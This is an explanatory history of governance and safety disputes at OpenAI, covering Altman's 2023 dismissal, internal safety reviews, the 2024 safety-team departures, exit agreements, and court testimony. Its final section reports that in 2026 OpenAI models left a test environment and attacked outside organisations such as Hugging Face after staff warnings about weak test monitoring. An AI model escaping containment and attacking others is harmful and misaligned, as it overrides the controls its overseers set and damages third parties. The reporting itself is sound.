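OpenAI's directors explained Altman's dismissal so briefly that people online came up with conspiracy theories about it. The directors had stopped believing what Altman told them, and they thought he had been dishonest about safety procedures, among other things. The documents and testimony released since the dismissal do not show that they were trying to stop a dangerous model. People still disagree about whether the dispute was over safety.

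### Five days

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman ran the company, Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were independent directors, who did not work there. Sutskever and the independent directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove him and Brockman from the board. The vote took place on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, and the announcement followed the next day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

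OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. On 21 November the board decided to rehire both men. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

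### The complaints and Sutskever's memos

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He said so in sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, which a user of the forum LessWrong posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He had made no plans because removal did not seem feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Then several of them left in quick succession, for different reasons.

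Sutskever's reasons are harder to determine. Fortune (2024) reported in September 2024 that he had raised alarms about Altman not paying attention to the risks of AI. But most of the passages from his memo that lawyers discussed with him at the deposition were about how Altman treated people. In one, Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati's complaints were also about working for Altman. She had written a critical review of him, and Sutskever believed that Altman had subtly retaliated against her for it.

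After Sutskever discussed his views with the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a memo and sent it only to those three, using a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

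Sutskever wrote the memo at the time of the dispute, but he wrote it to make a case and checked very little of it. Murati gave him most or all of the screenshots. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also relied on Murati for the claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman about it. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of them, but he did not know whether they had.

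The memo could still be accurate, since a screenshot of a message is good evidence of what someone wrote, whoever supplied it. But Murati selected the material the directors saw, so the memo does not independently confirm her complaints.

Accounts of the memos' length differ, probably because there were two memos. The 52-page figure covers only the one about Altman, which became Exhibit 19 at Sutskever's deposition. The page numbers fit this. Eddy called page 529 the second page, so a 52-page document would run from 528 to 579, and Eddy was still asking about the same document at page 570. Sutskever also sent the directors a separate memo criticising Brockman, so a count of both would be higher. Musk's lawyers did not have the Brockman memo when they questioned Sutskever. At the end of October 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld an order that Sutskever produce it and wrote that the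 board had reviewed it before firing Altman, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025).

#### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that put Anthropic's approach to safety in a better light than OpenAI's. She later said that this enraged Altman and that he started lying to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, May 2024). Sutskever testified that he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish such a paper, that he discussed her removal with Altman, and that he supported it at least at one point. Both men could have honestly believed that she should go. But if Altman misrepresented other directors' views, as Toner claimed, he was doing to the board what Murati said he did to his executives.

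The quarrel may also explain why the directors hurried. If Toner had left, the remaining critics would have outnumbered Altman and Brockman three to two, and one new director friendly to Altman would have made it a tie. Sutskever, however, testified that the board rushed because it was inexperienced.

### The public statement and the staff revolt

The board wrote in its announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples and did not accuse him of neglecting safety. The announcement is the best contemporaneous evidence of the directors' official reason, but its wording could refer to a lack of candor about almost anything.

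The lack of detail hurt the directors at once. Murati testified that she pressed them for a fuller justification and had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This is odd, because Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the decision. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* also describes her as privately supporting the board's decision at first while talking to Altman about a possible return. She may have wanted the directors to correct Altman rather than fire him, or she may have changed her mind once she saw the effect on OpenAI, which she testified "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

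Sutskever changed course within days and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He told the jury in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026), and he denied having worried about losing his shares.

The letter shows how much support Altman had among the staff, but not what they thought of the accusations, which they had not seen. Sutskever had shown his memo to nobody at OpenAI outside the board, except probably Murati. Employees were choosing between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not explain themselves. Microsoft's offer to Altman and Brockman also made it believable that hundreds of employees would leave together and carry on the same work at Microsoft.

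Sutskever and Brockman had expected threats to resign to lose their force as AGI approached. In 2023 such threats were very powerful, but they restrained the directors, who were supposed to check the chief executive.

The directors also talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

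Eddy used her questions to suggest that Toner had ties to Anthropic. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. By Sutskever's account, the talks began after the dismissal, when the board needed a new chief executive, so they are poor evidence of a plot to hand OpenAI to a competitor. They suggest, however, that some directors cared less about OpenAI's independence than about who would run it. When executives argued that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought the answer at that moment was "definitely 'No'".

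### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the previous directors had described their reasons accurately in November, and had expected the dismissal to ease management problems but not foreseen how much it would destabilise the company. The lawyers also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer.

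According to the summary, the decision resulted from a loss of trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Taylor, who had become chair, told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman" and that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

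WilmerHale's review cleared Altman less fully than some reports implied. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion and that his conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the board was entitled to fire him but not obliged to. Good Morning America reported this as a finding that his removal was not warranted, which is a different claim.

Outsiders also have to take the summary on trust. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report, which OpenAI did not publish, but OpenAI mentions only briefings in its own account. Taylor and Summers, who hired the firm, had joined the board when Altman was brought back, and a finding that he had to leave would have caused a second crisis at the company. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

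Still, Toner and McCauley, the two directors who had most reason to object, did not contradict the finding about safety. In a joint statement, they repeated what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). They did not say that they had been worried about a product, though they easily could have.

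### What the witnesses said later

Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024. She said that Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" whenever the board raised a concern, and that after years of this all four directors who fired him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. She testified similarly at the 2026 trial, describing "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving his honesty and resistance to oversight.

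McCauley testified by video that the board had "buckets of concerns", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. These included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. She had heard about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. She said the nonprofit was supposed to control the business so that OpenAI could resist pressure from investors, but this could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

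An earlier complaint fits that description. Shivon Zilis, Musk's former liaison with OpenAI, was on the board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis now works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. But she was describing the whole board's concern, and the other directors could have contradicted her. ChatGPT might not have counted as dangerous under the approval rule Altman proposed in 2015, but directors cannot judge that if they learn of a launch too late.

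Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos" and of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported, evidently by mistake, that Musk had created the chaos.) Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo and used it to accuse Altman of lying.

These witnesses broadly agree, but they were not independent in 2023, since the directors relied on Sutskever and Sutskever relied on Murati. They also had different interests. Murati and Sutskever had each founded an AI company by the time they testified. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His testimony is more credible because he did not withdraw the accusation of lying, even though he had these reasons to be gentle with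 the company.

Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, questioned Altman about the testimony of all four during cross-examination. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, when he had an indirect interest. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* pointed out that the verdict did not settle whom to believe.

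### The test of GPT-4 in India

Two of the accusations against Altman directly concern safety procedures, and both involve OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB). The DSB was an internal group, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed new models before release.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India as part of a new version of its Bing search engine. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, drawing on press reports, wrote in a letter to Altman that OpenAI had not yet released the model and the DSB had not approved it. They said Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The reversal makes this the better established of the two incidents, because Microsoft had reason to keep denying it.

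Altman's role is less clear. *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that he attended what was apparently a board meeting without telling the directors about the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Microsoft ran the test, so Altman may not have been responsible for the missing approval. Whether he deceived the directors depends on whether he knew about the test by then. If he did, he should have told them, because a partner had tested an unreleased model on the public before OpenAI's reviewers had finished reviewing it.

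The India test showed that Microsoft could use a model before the review was complete. It was not quite what Dario Amodei had feared from the Microsoft deal, because there are no reports that OpenAI's safety staff asked Microsoft to wait and were refused.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, testified that the model did not present a huge risk. She objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. That may well be true, but it does not address her objection about India.

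### GPT-4 Turbo and the missing legal advice

The second accusation concerns GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered, "No." Futurism's *Under Oath* also reports this answer. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that she then made sure the model went through the review anyway.

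The new model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's memo has a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", with screenshots from Murati. When Eddy asked about this, she called it "the Turbo matter". The section also shows that Murati had already made her accusation in 2023, before the trial.

But Sutskever could add nothing to it. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." At the time he had thought he knew, because he fully believed Murati. He said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view of what happened, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Two witnesses described the incident under oath, but the evidence for it comes from Murati and her screenshots.

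Molo gave a more serious version at the trial, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume this was true, and Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is reasonable, but the assumption conflicts with Murati's account that the model did go through the review. If she is right, Altman gave her false information that might have caused the review to be skipped, and she prevented that.

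Altman may instead have made a mistake. Lawyers often give qualified answers, and a busy chief executive who wants to launch a product could hear "probably not necessary" as "not necessary". Murati's testimony is good evidence that what he told her was wrong, but weaker evidence that he knew it. Altman's general denial does not help much, because he did not say what he thought Kwon had told him. Kwon could have cleared up much of this in 2023 if Sutskever had asked him.

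A completed review would not have guaranteed the model was safe. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test for safety, because making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry". According to Lopatto and Field, she said the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### Candour or safety

The case for calling this a management dispute rests heavily on the testimony of Murati, whom Altman allegedly misled about the review. She testified that her criticism of him was "completely management related". She wanted him "to lead, and lead with clarity", without undermining her, and she wanted him to keep his job. Because she was the executive who dealt with the GPT-4 Turbo incident and she did not treat it as a safety emergency, it is hard to argue that it was one.

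Sutskever's behaviour supports the same conclusion. If he had feared that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, he would have wanted to know whether it had passed its review, but he never found out. He used the incident as an example of Altman lying. The memo also covered many disputes with no obvious connection to safety, including the one over how the company would be run, in which his own authority was at stake.

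On the other side, a safety review can prevent a bad release only if the people who can stop the release know whether the review happened. The directors could not test models themselves, so they depended on what Altman told them. If he was willing to mislead them or his executives about a harmless model, they could not trust him to be honest about a dangerous one. McCauley reasoned similarly when she testified that the board had growing doubts about its oversight just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Amodei had made much the same argument about Altman in his private notes years earlier.

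This argument conflicts less with WilmerHale's findings than it appears to. The firm found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, but a false statement about a review is a problem of trust even if the product is safe. The summary doesn't explain why the directors thought trust mattered so much. Murati's testimony doesn't explain this either, because she was describing her own complaints and not the directors' decision.

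The four directors would probably have fired Altman even without the India test and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, because they would still have had Murati's complaints, Toner's belief that he was lying to get rid of her, and years of explanations they no longer believed. They might have tolerated all of that from the head of an ordinary software company, particularly one as successful as OpenAI. But their beliefs about AGI made his alleged dishonesty seem more dangerous, so safety was part of the reason for the dismissal, even though they were not trying to stop any particular model.

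By 2025 Sutskever had become less hopeful about finding a better leader. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be skilled at using power, and that choosing that person will be "like choosing between different politicians". If so, it matters a good deal whether a board can learn what is happening at the company without relying on its chief executive. In March 2024, OpenAI announced the WilmerHale findings and an anonymous hotline for any employee or contractor to report problems.

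## Resignations from OpenAI's safety teams, 2024

Ilya Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after Sam Altman returned as chief executive. He formally left in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week. OpenAI then closed the team. In public posts, Leike accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. Few former employees had criticised OpenAI so openly. One likely reason, which the news site Vox reported the same day, was that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticise it and telling them they could lose their shares if they refused.

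### The Superalignment team and the promise of 20%

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to prepare for superintelligence, by which it meant AI far more capable than AGI. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might even lead to human extinction. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling it.

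Developers relied on people to judge a model's answers, which works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. The team expected this to fail with a system much smarter than its judges. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on a vast scale to do much of the remaining alignment work. Before then, the team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and study how models behave on tasks that nobody can check. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model, and deliberately train some models to misbehave to test whether its methods caught them.

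This work takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised to devote 20% of what it had obtained by then to the problem over four years. Farrow and Marantz wrote in their New Yorker investigation that this could be worth more than a billion dollars, and Leike told them the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool".

The 20% pledge was also vague. OpenAI first pledged the computing power to "this effort", just after introducing the new team, but later on the page pledged it to solving the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI gave no schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

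Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. The team's share came out of a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra processors between budgets, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

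Farrow and Marantz later reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it had between 1 and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

The 1 to 2% is a share of all OpenAI's computing power, but the promise covered only what it had secured by July 2023. If the total had since grown to between two and a half and five times that amount, 1 to 2% of it would equal 5% of the July 2023 amount, which would satisfy the "5% a year" reading. On the reading that left most of the computing power to the fourth year, OpenAI could not have broken the promise before 2027. But both readings are generous to OpenAI. Leike reportedly complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been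 realistic. If she said that, at least one senior executive thought OpenAI could not keep its promise.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have spoken to both publications, and neither cites the company's allocation records. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the refusals are harder to explain as punishment for Sutskever's vote, and the safety researchers may simply have kept losing an ordinary competition for scarce chips.

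The team managed to publish some research. In December 2023, it described experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising superintelligence.

### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's reply

Leike wrote on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research.

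Leike had held this view for some time. After GPT-4's release in March 2023, he emailed board members that "OpenAI has been going off the rails on its mission", according to Farrow and Marantz. He wrote that the company put product and revenue first, more capable models second, and alignment and safety third. He added that companies like Google were learning to deploy faster and ignore safety problems. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but the email makes it very unlikely that he invented the complaint when he resigned.

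Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI's safety work had to keep pace with "the stakes of each new model". They called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Some researchers would share that preference, since it is hard to study a system that does not exist. But Sutskever and Leike had never proposed purely theoretical work, and had written in their announcement that they could study many of the problems on existing models. The reply, as Kahn reports it, did not address the missing computing power.

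OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. At least six more safety researchers from various teams had left in recent months. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Vox he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced on 22 May that she was leaving too, and warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by sowing division among them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, pointed out that dozens of people still worked on safety at OpenAI, and that the company had hired hundreds of people since ChatGPT, many from product, sales and marketing. That hiring alone could have changed the company's priorities, even if nobody had decided to care less about safety.

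### The testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, a few days before Leike's posts. In July The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. People familiar with the launch told the newspaper that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew the test results.

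An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the team had completed them, though with little time to spare.

These accounts are compatible, because the employees complained that OpenAI had set the date before running the tests, not that it had skipped them. A bad result would have meant cancelling a public event at short notice. Google had put its reviewers in a similar position when it announced Bard a month before they gave their opinion. In August OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-4o, which rated the risk as medium for persuasion and low in the other categories. That suggests the hurry did no great harm in this case, although the company was assessing its own model, and a rushed test is more likely to miss something.

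### The exit agreements

Start-up employees often receive much of their pay as equity, a share in the company that they earn gradually by staying there. People generally assume that the company cannot take equity back once it has vested, meaning the employee has earned it. At OpenAI, an employee's equity could be worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI gave departing employees a general release of legal claims against the company and an agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that these terms banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

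Former employees then gave Vox hundreds of pages of company documents, which showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign the release. A termination letter gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity".

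After another employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead said he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are the occasional events at which a private company lets people sell their shares for cash. He would still have owned his shares, but might have had no way to sell them for years.

#### What Altman said he knew

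Altman apologised on X the day after the first Vox article. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

The leaked documents made this harder to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Several clauses in those papers gave OpenAI power over vested equity, including one that let it reduce a dismissed employee's holding to nothing "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, had signed a termination letter that set out the 60-day condition in plain language. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019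 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know, and they do show that he had the opportunity to find out. But his signature does not prove that he knew how staff were using the clauses against people who left, because chief executives sign long legal papers without reading them closely. Kwon's position is more awkward, because the letter he signed was short and clear, and by his own account his team had found the problem weeks before Vox published anything.

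OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, but the threat to do so still worked if people believed it and signed, and most did.

#### What OpenAI withdrew

Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from those they had already signed, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them.

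OpenAI was less clear about tender offers. It said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. This was a forecast, so the company could still have excluded a critic from a sale without breaking a promise.

This is one of the few disputes in which OpenAI clearly reversed a policy, and it did so within days. Kwon said his team had already noticed the clause, so OpenAI might have dropped it eventually. But OpenAI had used these terms for about five years and announced a change only after Vox published them.

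#### Five years of silence

If the provision dated from 2019, it may have applied to anyone who left OpenAI between the Microsoft deal and May 2024, including the people who left to found Anthropic. None of the accounts of the split says whether they signed. Dario Amodei's public remarks about OpenAI were mild in 2022 and much harsher later. Such an agreement could help explain the change, as could the growing rivalry between the two companies.

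The secrecy clause probably damaged the historical record of these disputes more than the ban on criticism did. Reporters and researchers could see that people left OpenAI and said little, but had no way of knowing that former staff had to stay silent to keep their shares. They could reasonably have concluded that those who left had little to complain about. A lack of public complaints from those years is therefore poor evidence that staff were satisfied.

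The agreements also affected who spoke and how. Kahn's sources asked to stay anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity, which makes their accounts harder to check. Kokotajlo had refused to sign and expected to lose his shares. Someone willing to give up that much money is likely to feel strongly, while someone with milder doubts had good reason to sign and keep quiet, so the early public critics may have been angrier than the typical person who left.

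### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported it the same day. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were from OpenAI and six were anonymous. Stuart Russell, who was later Musk's expert witness, endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know things about the risks of their systems that they have little obligation to share, and that employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover illegal conduct, but releasing a poorly tested model may be perfectly legal. They asked companies to make four commitments:

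- not to enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risks
- to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

The headline on Burga's article was stronger than the letter, which described no particular danger that either company had concealed. Nobody could therefore test the letter as an accusation, but the signatories were mainly asking for rules that would let someone make a specific accusation safely.

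OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was important, and that staff could already use an anonymous hotline, which it had announced in March along with the WilmerHale findings. The hotline partly met the second request, but the signatories wanted a route that also reached people outside the company. OpenAI had acted on the first request before the letter appeared, by giving up most of its non-disparagement terms. The fourth request became an issue again in 2026, when OpenAI dismissed safety researchers who said their colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns, as CBS News described in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

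### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to take part in *Musk v. Altman* as friends of the court, who have no claim of their own but want to inform the judge. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. Fortune (2025) reported that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. Kokotajlo and Krueger were among the twelve, and so was Rosie Campbell, who later testified for Musk.

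The most personal accusation came from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic. In a three-page declaration, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his involvement in them. Markov spoke formally and under his own name, which few critics of OpenAI had done a year earlier. But he worked for a competitor, and whether Altman lied still depends on what Altman knew when he signed the documents.

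OpenAI responded that the nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same. It had countersued Musk the same week, accusing him of using bad-faith tactics to slow it down. The former employees agreed with Musk that the nonprofit should keep control, but they did not necessarily share his other views. Their brief is good evidence of what OpenAI had led its staff to expect, but weaker evidence about safety, because a company can change its structure without making its models more dangerous.

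### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to prepare the world for it. The team was particularly worried that a few companies might end up controlling most of the world's AI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on the subject, left in October 2024 (Meyer 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*), and OpenAI then closed the team. The Mendocino Voice suggests that the Superalignment team closed at the same time, but it had closed in May.

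On 7 May 2026 Campbell told the jury that people had often talked about AGI and safety in her early days at OpenAI. "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization," she said, as *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported. About half her team left rather than take another job at the company, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She left because she saw no other role there where she could do the work she wanted, and she thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work.

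She had also signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return. She testified that she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her testimony corrects Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, which treated the threat to quit as a sign that the vast majority of employees preferred a more traditional start-up. Many probably did, but she signed for nearly the opposite reason.

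#### What she conceded

Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI. She added that building a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission she had signed up for. The Mendocino Voice instead reported that she accepted that commercial products required computing power but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

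Both reports could be accurate, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which does not strictly require OpenAI to build AGI itself. The concession still weakened Musk's case. If AGI takes more money than donors will give, a company that wanted to build it could not avoid some commercial activity, and the argument is then about how much the products should influence everything else.

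Her other concession, that OpenAI probably handled safety better than xAI, embarrassed Musk. But it did not rebut her main point, that OpenAI paid less attention to long-term safety in 2024 than in 2021.

#### Where the work went

Zico Kolter, the OpenAI board member who had put the number of safety staff at about 200, testified that other teams were doing some of the research that the two closed teams had done. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* lists the groups he described, which work on guardrails and evaluations, OpenAI's framework for severe risks, training models to follow human values, the rules for how models should behave, and investigations.

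Closing a separate safety team can be sensible. Researchers who sit with the people building a model may have more influence over it than a small group elsewhere that cannot get enough processors. But researchers on a product's schedule may repeatedly put off long-term questions to prepare for the next launch. Kolter said only that some of the research had continued. Preparing society for AGI, the main job of Campbell's team, does not obviously belong to any of the groups he named.

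During the trial, OpenAI declined to comment on its current approach to AGI alignment. Farrow and Marantz had earlier asked to interview its researchers on existential safety, meaning the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, and a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." He may not have known the term, but OpenAI had warned of human extinction when it announced the Superalignment team less than three years before.

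## Security warnings and dismissals at OpenAI, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly. Here a harmful event followed a written warning on the same subject, whereas in most of the earlier disputes the feared harm did not happen or would have been hard to trace to a company's decision.

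Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. Lawmakers have since raised the emails and the dismissals together, but the public evidence does not connect them. The newspaper that revealed the emails did not name the people who wrote them, and the three researchers do not say in their public letter that they wrote the emails.

### The emails and the release date

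*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) made the emails public on 29 September. The two employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models well enough during testing to measure how advanced they were or to keep them secure. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security protocols, according to Business Standard's reprint of the article (2026).

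The Times said only that the emails were sent "months" before the attack, so they probably date from the first half of 2026 or a little earlier. It reported a concern but no list of measures, and it did not name the executives who replied. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved, according to a Chinese account of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). This does not establish who answered the emails.

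The warning is well documented because reporters saw the messages. The claim that OpenAI did nothing about it depends on the two employees' accounts, and they may not have known about every change the company made.

OpenAI's staff had made a similar complaint about the tests before GPT-4o's launch in 2024. Those tests were meant to protect the public from a model OpenAI had not yet released, whereas in 2026 a test itself caused the harm. Most of the safeguards that people at OpenAI had argued over since 2015, such as board approval for dangerous releases and the Deployment Safety Board's reviews, applied at release. They could do little about a model that caused damage before anyone had decided to launch it.

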